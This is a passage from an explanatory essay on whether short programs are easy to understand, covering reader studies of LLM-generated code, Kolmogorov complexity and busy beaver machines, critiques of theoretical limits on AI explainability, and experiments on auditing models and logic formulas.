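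Eighteen students said the code contained Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`. Thirteen mentioned unfamiliar library functions, and seven had trouble with basic ideas such as recursion. Zi and colleagues found that the code behind the complaints about style and syntax was typically concise, idiomatic Python. One student said a function was hard to follow at first because it was all on one line. For these readers, a longer version with an ordinary loop might have been easier.

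Nobody in the study read human-written code, so the results don't show that a professional programmer's Python would have been clearer to beginners. Neither comments nor loops made a significant difference, but a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

### One plausible line

Programmers with more experience also misread short pieces of generated code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who knew Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false, and programmers use it to check a function's result. Each participant saw ten functions, which they could assume were correct, and judged whether an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 described each function correctly.

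One of the functions takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion, where `ret` is the function's result:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. But the assertion keeps both of the 1s in `l1`, so it compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

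Overall, people accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted how well they did.

The researchers had left out very long assertions, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation. The incorrect assertions had slightly higher McCabe scores, but this difference didn't explain the gap in accuracy. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They did better when they could match each condition in the assertion to a requirement in the description.

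Comments written by a language model didn't improve people's accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what an assertion checked, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

### Does it help to have written the code?

In both experiments, people read code they had not helped produce. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared such code with code that people had written themselves or produced with a model's help. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java. Each participant wrote one method unaided, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a small model by current standards, with reasoning turned off.

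The experimenter then introduced four faults into each of the two methods participants had produced and five into the one they hadn't seen, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants hadn't known this test was coming, and they looked for the faults without running the code.

| | Self-written | Produced with the model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
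| Time per fault, adjusted for task and experience | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked faults that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| People who gave their understanding the top rating | 24 of 33 | 17 of 33 | not asked |

All the differences in time per fault were statistically significant, although the one between self-written and generated code only just was (p = 0.043).

Before the test, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood the two methods they had produced. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the generated code higher. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But most people gave their own code the top rating, which left little room for a difference.

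Much of people's advantage with their own code seems to come from memory. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own method, compared with 34% in the generated one. They found roughly 76% of the remaining faults in their own code and 72% in the generated code. This calculation is crude, because the remembered faults may also have been the easiest to spot, but it suggests that people would lose much of their advantage as they forgot the details of their code.

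The gap between generated and unseen code is larger. The model's style probably doesn't explain it, because a model also wrote the unseen code for two of the three tasks. But people who had solved a task knew both the problem and the code, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two kinds of familiarity. The analysis also didn't adjust for method length.

Among people who used the chatbot, those who kept more of the model's lines took longer to find each fault, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. They may have thought less about the code as they produced it, or weaker programmers may have relied on the model more. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Balepur and co-authors in which students built a website. Students who used a coding agent did substantially worse than those who used a chatbot on questions about what their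 own code was for.

In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took about ten minutes less to produce a method with the chatbot, but they then took about 30 seconds longer to search it for faults and missed more of them. In a real project, the missed faults could take up far more time than those 30 seconds.

### The effect of a label

A model had written both methods, but one participant thought a person had written the unseen one and said it was easier to follow because people write clearer code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how such beliefs affect reading. They showed people human-written code and told them that a model had written parts of it.

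The researchers recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations and tracked their eyes while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, although the researchers shortened it and added some faults. In two of the files, they labelled one or two passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same passages without labels, so the code could not explain any difference between the two groups.

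People looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference for the simplest passages. One developer explained that a person who writes strangely complex code probably has a reason for it, but the same code from a model just seems strange.

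The label didn't change how far people's eyes jumped between one point and the next. People who skim make longer jumps, so Khojah and colleagues use jump length to measure thoroughness. They conclude that participants took more time without reading more closely. Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time, because each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and several went back and forth between it and the code.

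The researchers didn't measure how many faults people found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Still, a study that compares human and generated code should hide from participants which is which, because differences in reading time may otherwise reflect their expectations of language models.

### Is generated code too long?

In Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay's *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 20 university students each solved two Python tasks with GitHub Copilot (running GPT-4.1) and two with no outside help. Solutions written with Copilot averaged 75 lines, compared with 46 for those written without help. The Copilot solutions also had about twice as many function calls and a lower Maintainability Index (76 compared with 86, where higher is better).

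The students' unaided solutions were often shorter because they were unfinished. Only 19 of the 40 unaided solutions ran without errors, compared with 35 of the 40 written with Copilot. The Copilot solutions' lower Maintainability Index is weak evidence of a problem beyond length, because the index partly measures length. Nobody in the study had to understand or extend another person's solution.

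Generated code looks better in other automatic checks. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) used SonarQube to compare generated and human-written Python solutions, and reports that the generated ones had fewer bugs and needed less effort to fix. On competition-level problems, however, they sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions did not.

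Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*. They gave 2,735 programming tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, and paired each solution with one a person had written before 2022. The tasks came from open-source projects and LeetCode, a website of programming problems. To score the code, they trained a readability model on 360 snippets that people had judged. In tests, this model agreed with those judgements about three-quarters of the time.

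The generated code scored higher in 57% of the pairs from open-source projects and 51% of those from LeetCode, so there was little difference. The researchers then read 1,000 pairs and recorded what was wrong with the lower-scoring solution in each. The most common problems in the human code were missing comments and inconsistent style. In the generated code, the most common problem was needless complexity, followed by comments that repeated what the code already made clear. Some generated solutions also had several variables that served the same purpose, or unnecessary blank lines.

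The generated code more often contained things a reader didn't need, even though the researchers had chosen the most readable of the five models' solutions for each task. But they relied on the readability model and their own judgement, so the comparison doesn't show how often these problems lead readers to misunderstand the code.

### Would shorter code be easier to understand?

None of these studies varied length alone or tested whether people understand generated code better when the model is told to keep it short. Ye and colleagues came closest, by varying the prompts for 328 simpler problems. Claude 4.6's code got significantly higher readability scores when the prompt included a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid than when it contained only the request. But differences between the prompts explained less than 30% of the variation in scores, and again no readers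 took part.

They also give an example in which a model first wrote a function that says whether a number is positive, negative or zero, and whether it is even or odd. The first version has 13 lines, not counting comments. This is how it finds the sign:

```
if x > 0:
    result = "positive"
elif x == 0:
    result = "zero"
else:
    result = "negative"
```

After a request for something more readable, with no unnecessary comments or repeated variables, the model returned a version with six lines. It deals with zero first and then finds the sign in one line:

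```
sign = "positive" if x > 0 else "negative"
```

Both versions give the same answers. The shorter one removes a variable that only held the final text, which would probably help any reader. In the experiment on bloated grammars, students did much worse when the researchers added useless code. But the shorter version also replaces an ordinary `if` statement with a compact form that beginners may not know. Testing a third version that removes the variable but keeps the ordinary `if` would separate the effects of the two changes. Students like those in Zi and colleagues' study might do best with that version, and experienced programmers with the six-line one.

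## Why can a very short program be beyond understanding?

A beginner who can't read compact Python can learn the notation, but other short programs remain hard to understand even for people who know every symbol. Two computer scientists found this with the bin-packing heuristic c14. The theory of computation explains why such programs exist and shows how small they can be. It also defines simplicity exactly, and some researchers have used that definition to argue that nobody can fully explain a complex AI system in a text short enough to read.

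### The length of the shortest program

This definition of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a function g, Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines it as

K(g) = the smallest |p| such that U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x.

Here p is a program written in bits, |p| is its length, and U is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. In practice, U is a programming language and the software that runs it.

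Kolmogorov complexity (K) depends on what a program does, not on how someone wrote it. The Python functions `trick` and `digits` do the same job, so they have the same K, even if one is clearer than the other.

K also depends on the language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest program for g in one language has K₁(g) bits. To run it in a second language, we can write an interpreter for the first language in the second and put the program after it. So K₂(g) is at most K₁(g) plus the length of the interpreter and a few bits to mark where it ends. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives the invariance theorem:

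|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on g.

Rao points out that the constant becomes negligible for complex enough functions. If the shortest program has a billion bits, a 100,000-bit interpreter adds only 0.01% to the length. But most programs people read are far shorter than an interpreter. The staircase program has six words in Karel's language, whereas a Python version written from scratch would first have to define the grid, the markers and the robot's movements. Feldman's hardest concept also had a much shorter formula once the language included "or else".

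We could design a language in which the single bit 1 means "run c14" and every other program is a 0 followed by ordinary code. This language is still universal, and no program in it is shorter than the one that runs c14. So we can't use the invariance theorem to decide which of two five-line programs is simpler.

Nor can anyone compute K in general. A short program for g proves that K(g) is no larger than that program's length, but to prove that nothing shorter works, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Suppose somebody did have a program that computes the Kolmogorov complexity of any text. They could add a few lines that go through all possible texts in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. If the whole program took 50,000 bits, it would print a text that, by definition, no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no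 such program exists. (If the program were longer than a million bits, we could repeat the argument with a higher limit.)

### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a few internal states. A table says what to do for each combination of state and symbol. This is the table of a five-state machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989:

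| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

"1RB" means write a 1, move one cell to the right and go to state B. The machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. In its first four steps it writes four 1s, and in the next three it goes back and erases two of them. Anyone can continue like this, but the machine halts only after 47,176,870 steps, which would take a person about 18 months at one step per second without a break.

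The table contains very little information. Each of the ten entries is either "halt" or one of 20 instructions (combinations of two symbols, two directions and five states), so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, and 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof by an online collaboration called bbchallenge. It shows that no five-state machine runs for longer than the record-holder and then halts. Such a record-holder is called a busy beaver. One mathematician had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

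A much better description of the machine has existed since 1993. After 15 steps, the tape holds an unbroken block of six 1s, and the machine is in state A with its head just to the left of the block. It keeps returning to this arrangement with larger blocks. If the current block has x cells, then:

- if x = 3k, the next block has 5k + 6 cells
- if x = 3k + 1, the next block has 5k + 9 cells
- if x = 3k + 2, the machine soon halts.

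Starting from an empty tape, the blocks have 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284 cells. The last number is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine stops. These three rules take about as much text as the table but replace 47 million steps with 14 small calculations. They show how the machine works, though perhaps not why it lasts so long. The only reason may be that the first 14 numbers happen not to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

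Some five-state machines that never halt were harder to explain. To find the record, the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Algorithms decided all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far more than any computer could run one by one. Another, Skelet #17, has a program of only ten entries, but the proof that it never halts takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

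### A machine nobody can settle

With six states, there are machines that nobody has been able to settle at all. The best known is Antihydra, which takes 56 bits to specify. bbchallenge's contributors worked out what it does, and it comes down to a simple game with a number and a counter. The number starts at 8 and the counter at 0. At each turn:

1. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
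2. Multiply the number by one and a half, rounding down.

The number goes through 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40, and the counter goes to 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. The machine halts only if the counter falls below zero, which would take more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the counter rises by half a point per turn on average. Treating the sequence as random, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of the machine halting at less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that the machine never halts. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it's even, or triple it and add 1 if it's odd.

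People can read Antihydra's table, work out its next step, and say what its parts are for. But they still don't know whether it ever halts, and reading the table more carefully probably won't help. In October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, not counting equivalent ones, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*.

Computers can help find descriptions like the one for Antihydra. A Russian news article, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), describes a system based on Google's Gemini that found compact rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them correct in Lean 4, another proof language. The rules cover many steps at once, but no one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

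### Rice's theorem and its limits

Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any method that works for some programs fails for others (Quanta Magazine, 2025). So no program can compute the busy beaver record for every number of states. If one could, we could decide whether any machine halts by running it for the record number of steps for its number of states and checking whether it had stopped.

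Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every other question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns 0 for every input. For any Turing machine, we could write a program that ignores its input, runs the machine, and then returns 0. This program returns 0 for every input only if the machine halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

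The theorem has limited relevance to learned programs. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. It also applies only to languages that can express any computation. Decision trees and formulas always finish. A Karel program on a fixed grid with a limited number of markers can reach only finitely many situations, so a computer can detect when it repeats one. Undecidability therefore can't be why students misread Karel programs or bloated grammars.

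There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so a complete list of correct answers exists for them, even if nobody can find it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that short programs can be hard to understand. The busy beaver machines show how short a program can be and still be hard. A table for n states has 2n entries with 4n + 1 options each, which gives the number of bits below.

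| States | Bits | What people know about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | The record-holder halts after 47,176,870 steps |
| 6 | 56 | Antihydra probably never halts, but there is no proof |
| 25 | 333 | It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 372 | 7,842 | It never halts, but the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove this |
| 748 | 17,275 | It halts only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other |

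The 372-state machine comes from bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), and the others from Blanchard and colleagues. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the 25-state machine tests each even number in turn until it finds an exception. The 748-state machine, whose table takes about as many bits as a page of English, searches for a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but proving that from the axioms would also prove their consistency, which one of Gödel's theorems rules out.

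People designed the machines for Goldbach's conjecture and set theory, so they know exactly what those machines are for. They found the five- and six-state machines by searching, as they do with learned programs, and had to work out afterwards what the machines did.

### Counting the running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes, and two well-known measures correct this. Leonid Levin's measure, for a text y, is

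Kt(y) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t,

where p is a program that prints y and t is the number of steps it takes. Unlike K, it is computable in principle, because very slow programs can't give the smallest value and we can stop running them.

The five-state record-holder scores 69.5 this way, with 44 bits for its table and log₂ 47,176,870 ≈ 25.5 for its running time. Doubling the running time adds one point to the score, the same as one extra bit of text. This makes sense for a computer search that shares its time among all possible programs, since it takes about twice as long to find a program that is one bit longer or twice as slow. The score is less suitable for a reader, who could easily cope with 25 more bits of table but not with 47 million steps.

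Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time separately from program length. The depth of a text is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A random text is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the text and prints it. A complete table of the best moves in chess is probably deep. A short program could produce it by trying every game, but nobody knows a short program that would do so quickly.

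Unlike length, depth therefore reflects how much computation it takes to produce an output from a short description. But both measures describe the output rather than the program the reader is looking at. When the five-state machine halts, its tape is almost entirely the pattern 001, repeated 4,095 times. The machine takes 47 million steps to produce this tape, but the tape isn't deep, because a short program can print it almost immediately.

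Neither measure takes account of what the reader already knows. The line `n &= n - 1` has the same length and running time for a programmer who recognises it as for one who doesn't. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, use a measure that does depend on the reader, called V-information. It is

how uncertain z is without x − how uncertain z is given x,

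where only predictors from a chosen family V may do the predicting. Fel and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image. By the usual measure, it contains exactly as much information as the original, but a predictor without the key can extract almost none of it.

For a learned program, x would be its text, z its behaviour, and V the predictions a particular reader can make. The same program would then be informative to one reader and not to another, as the experiments with readers suggest. Fel and colleagues used simple linear predictors to study an image-recognition network, but nobody can write down V for a person. We would have to test readers to find out what they can predict from a program.

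### Must an explanation be short?

Even if short programs can be obscure, shortness might still be necessary for understanding. The usual argument for this starts by counting. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, including the empty one, so at most that many functions have a program that short. Ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these, or less than one in eight million, can have a program of 1,000 bits or less. For almost all the rest, we can hardly do better than list the 1,024 answers.

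The counting argument applies to functions picked at random, but the functions people want to learn usually have some structure, which is why learning from examples works. So we can't conclude from counting alone that a particular useful function lacks a short program.

Rao builds on the counting argument by treating a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most some threshold k, which represents the reader's mental capacity. Rao then proves that an explanation simpler than a model by more than a constant must give a different output from the model on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

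This is correct but weak, because the single disagreement could be on an input that never occurs. A model with a billion weights might also compute a function that has a short program, in which case the theorem allows a short, perfectly accurate explanation.

Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for random functions like those above, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers will usually be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation that lists three-quarters of the answers and gives "no" for the rest is about a quarter shorter than the full list but wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the list, or roughly 170 bits for ten inputs.

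Another of Rao's results concerns approximating smooth functions of several variables. One method is to cut the range of each variable into slices and record a value for every combination. With ten slices, three variables need 1,000 values and 20 variables need 10²⁰. Rao takes this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation shows only that this method becomes impractical, since a weighted sum of 20 variables can be described with just 21 numbers.

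Rao's definition of interpretable is a bigger problem. He writes that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. But Skelet #17 has only ten table entries, and explaining why it never halts took thousands of lines. Any complexity limit high enough to count ordinary short programs as interpretable would also count c14 and Antihydra. Since Rao's theorems assume that short programs are interpretable, they can't be evidence that people understand such programs.

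### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid this mistake by assuming only that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, not that every short one is. They argue that the following four conditions can't all hold:

- the AI works in a complex environment
- it performs well
- people can interpret the explanation of it
- the explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.

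Their theorem applies to any input x and output y. If E is the length of the explanation in bits, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives y in response to x, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. If y is the right answer, a good AI assigns it a high probability, so the first term is small.

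The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can be used to compress answers. Anyone who has it can calculate the AI's probabilities and assign short codes to likely answers, so encoding y takes only about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together describe y, so their combined length can't be less than that of y's shortest description. The remaining term on the left accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

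Suppose the right answer takes at least 10,000 bits to describe, even for someone who has the question, and the AI gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. Encoding the answer using the AI's probabilities then takes 10 bits. Ignoring the constant, a faithful explanation needs at least about 9,990 bits.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that we have to give up complete faithfulness, because we can't change the environment and don't want worse performance or unreadable explanations. They also recommend that AI governance assume explanations will always be incomplete.

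The inequality doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A program can always produce y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never more than the length of y plus a constant. This means the theorem never requires an explanation to be much longer than the answer. For an answer of 3,000 characters at seven bits each, an explanation of about 21,000 bits would satisfy it, and a person could read that in under three minutes at the average reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite. Even an explanation of the AI's behaviour on all inputs needs to be only about as long as the answer that is hardest to compress. The bound is lower still when many answers are acceptable, because a good AI then has to divide its probability among them.

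Suzuki and Wang use much larger numbers to show that long explanations are unreadable. They calculate that a person reading day and night could take in about four billion bits a year, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion. This is a good reason not to count a list of weights as an explanation, but the gap between 21,000 bits and 16 billion is huge. A page of text seems very unlikely to capture a chatbot's behaviour exactly, but the theorem doesn't prove that it can't.

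### Long texts that people can use

Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that people can understand a long explanation if it is regular. Their example is "01" repeated a million times, which has two million characters but is easy to grasp. They reply that a one-line program can print this string, so an AI with a long but regular explanation would also have a short one, which they believe their theorem rules out.

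Even if the theorem did rule them out, under this reply people can still understand a long text as long as its Kolmogorov complexity is small. It also doesn't follow that people should be given the shortest version. The final tape of the five-state machine has more than 12,000 symbols, and anyone can see the pattern in it. The ten-entry table that generates the tape is far shorter but shows no sign of the pattern. Similarly, c12 was longer than c14 but clearer.

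A long text can be usable even if it has little regularity. A telephone directory with a million entries has hardly any pattern in its numbers, so no short program could reproduce it, and nobody could memorise it. But the names are in alphabetical order, so anyone can find a number in a minute or two. If a learned program were a table like this, people could predict its output for any input by looking it up, but they couldn't explain why it gave that output.

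## Does a small program make its faults easier to find?

Someone who can look up a program's output may still not know whether it is right. Auditing a program means noticing its errors, checking it against what somebody wanted it to do, or repairing it. A short program should be easier to audit because it has fewer parts to check, but some faults are omissions. If the `last` program loses its conditions on `tail` and `empty`, every remaining part looks reasonable, and a reader has to notice what is missing.

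### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. In the first three experiments, some people used a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others used one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for every test apartment but one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

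In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. When people could see the model's weights, having fewer features helped them guess its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature model did worse than even the people who saw no weights.

Seeing the weights of an apartment-pricing model did not clearly help people notice its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One invented apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Its second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, almost as much as its entire floor area. A careful person should have estimated a much lower price than the model's, but people who could see the weights tended to stay closer to its prediction than people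 who could not.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting this mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole country | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | Harmful |
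| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No clear effect |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. The warning helped, but it also showed people where to look, and working that out is much of an auditor's job. The researchers suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases and produce such warnings.

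The researchers found a fault by reading the model. They saw that the weight for bathrooms was very large, then designed apartments to exploit it. They say this would have been harder if they couldn't have seen the weights. A small visible model may therefore help someone search for inputs that break it, but none of the four experiments asked participants to do this, since their task was to estimate prices.

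### Judging every path a robot could take

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked people to look for faults in formulas written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating how a system must behave over time. For example, `G[0,20]` means that a condition holds throughout steps 0 to 20, and `F[0,30]` means that it holds at some point in steps 0 to 30. Some learning systems produce such formulas from examples of behaviour, and researchers often call the results interpretable. Siu and co-authors examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

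Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps and must never come within one square of a guard. Someone proposes this formula to control it:

```
F[0,30](at goal) and G[0,20](more than one square from guard)
```

This formula allows many safe paths, but it also allows the robot to pass right beside the guard at step 25 and reach the goal at step 30. A reader can find this fault only by thinking of an unsafe path that the formula allows.

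In the experiment, 62 people judged formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each of 30 cases, they saw a map and a formula and said whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win (a "valid" formula), some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas in the full set were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

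People tended to answer that a formula was valid. Most of their answers were right for valid formulas but wrong for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, and neither their length nor their depth of nesting had a significant effect on accuracy, although people tended to make slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference either, but people preferred the English.

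Training helped a little. People who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 people most familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and co-authors also describe earlier work by Vinter and others on Z, another specification language. In that work, short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy.

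Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants played a simpler game, with the same rules as the robot example above, and judged ten formulas of 43 to 97 symbols as valid or invalid. Before answering, two groups had to draw paths that obeyed the formula, either three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that the paths obeyed the formula.

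| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths that the software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths took people much longer, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but this doesn't mean they did better than the people in the first study, who had three answers to choose from. As in the first study, the complexity of the formulas had no significant effect, and this time neither did familiarity with formal methods.

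The drawings suggest why the extra work didn't help more. In the group without software checks, 34% of the paths didn't obey the formula. But when a formula was faulty, people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rejected it. Those who accepted it could draw winning paths that obeyed the formula, but they missed the losing one. One participant had a better strategy. They imagined that the robot wanted to be caught and looked for a way it could manage this.

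These studies don't rule out an effect of length. All the formulas were short compared with the rules for a real robot, and Siu and colleagues think other difficulties may have hidden the effect of complexity. But the studies do show that a formula of a few dozen symbols can be too hard for most people to check.

### Repairing Karel programs

Trivedi and colleagues report a more encouraging result for repair. They asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve learned Karel programs that didn't fully solve three tasks: TopOff, FourCorners and Harvester (in which Karel has to pick up a marker from every square). With three edits, people raised the programs' rewards by 97.1% on average, and with five edits by 125%.

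This is direct evidence that people can improve a learned program by editing its text, which they could hardly do with a table of network weights. But the paper's acknowledgements thank only three people for taking part. The percentage gains also depend heavily on the programs' starting rewards. The highest possible reward is 1, so a program that earns 0.8 can improve by at most 25%, while one that earns 0.1 can improve by up to 900%. An average gain of 125% is therefore possible only if some programs started with low rewards.

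The study doesn't compare short programs with long ones, so it can't show that the short programs were easier to repair because of their size. In the experiment on bloated grammars, added length made students worse at a mix of choice and repair tasks. But other students had fixed the evolved robot grammar without understanding most of it, so the location of a fault may matter more than the amount of code around it.

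### Letting a computer search for the fault

A computer can sometimes check every case that people would miss. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks, mainly so that software could prove things about them. Their method, VIPER, lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the answers so far. It gives each situation a weight:

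weight = expected reward if the network plays on − expected reward after the worst action.

The tree therefore learns most from situations where a mistake would be serious. This probably explains why VIPER's trees are smaller than those of an older method, DAgger, which gives every situation the same weight. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score at the video game Pong, while DAgger's needed 7,967.

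The researchers also made a simpler version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to stop a bouncing ball from escaping. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests. To find out whether it could ever lose, they set out to prove that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down, it will be moving up again within 40 steps. Since the ball can turn around only by hitting the paddle, and the same situation then repeats, a proof for 40 steps covers a game of any length.

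Researchers used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution, to check whether a decision tree controlling the paddle in a game could ever lose. They gave Z3 the rules of the game, the tree and the condition that the paddle misses the ball. If these constraints had no solution, the tree could never lose. Z3 found a solution. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

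The researchers studied this case by hand and found a group of situations in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in those situations, and Z3 then proved that the new tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

Small size helps this kind of search because the verifier has to cover every leaf, or endpoint, of the tree. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, and Z3 has to allow for any of them at each of up to 40 steps. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves and therefore far more possible sequences of leaves, although Z3 can rule out many of them together.

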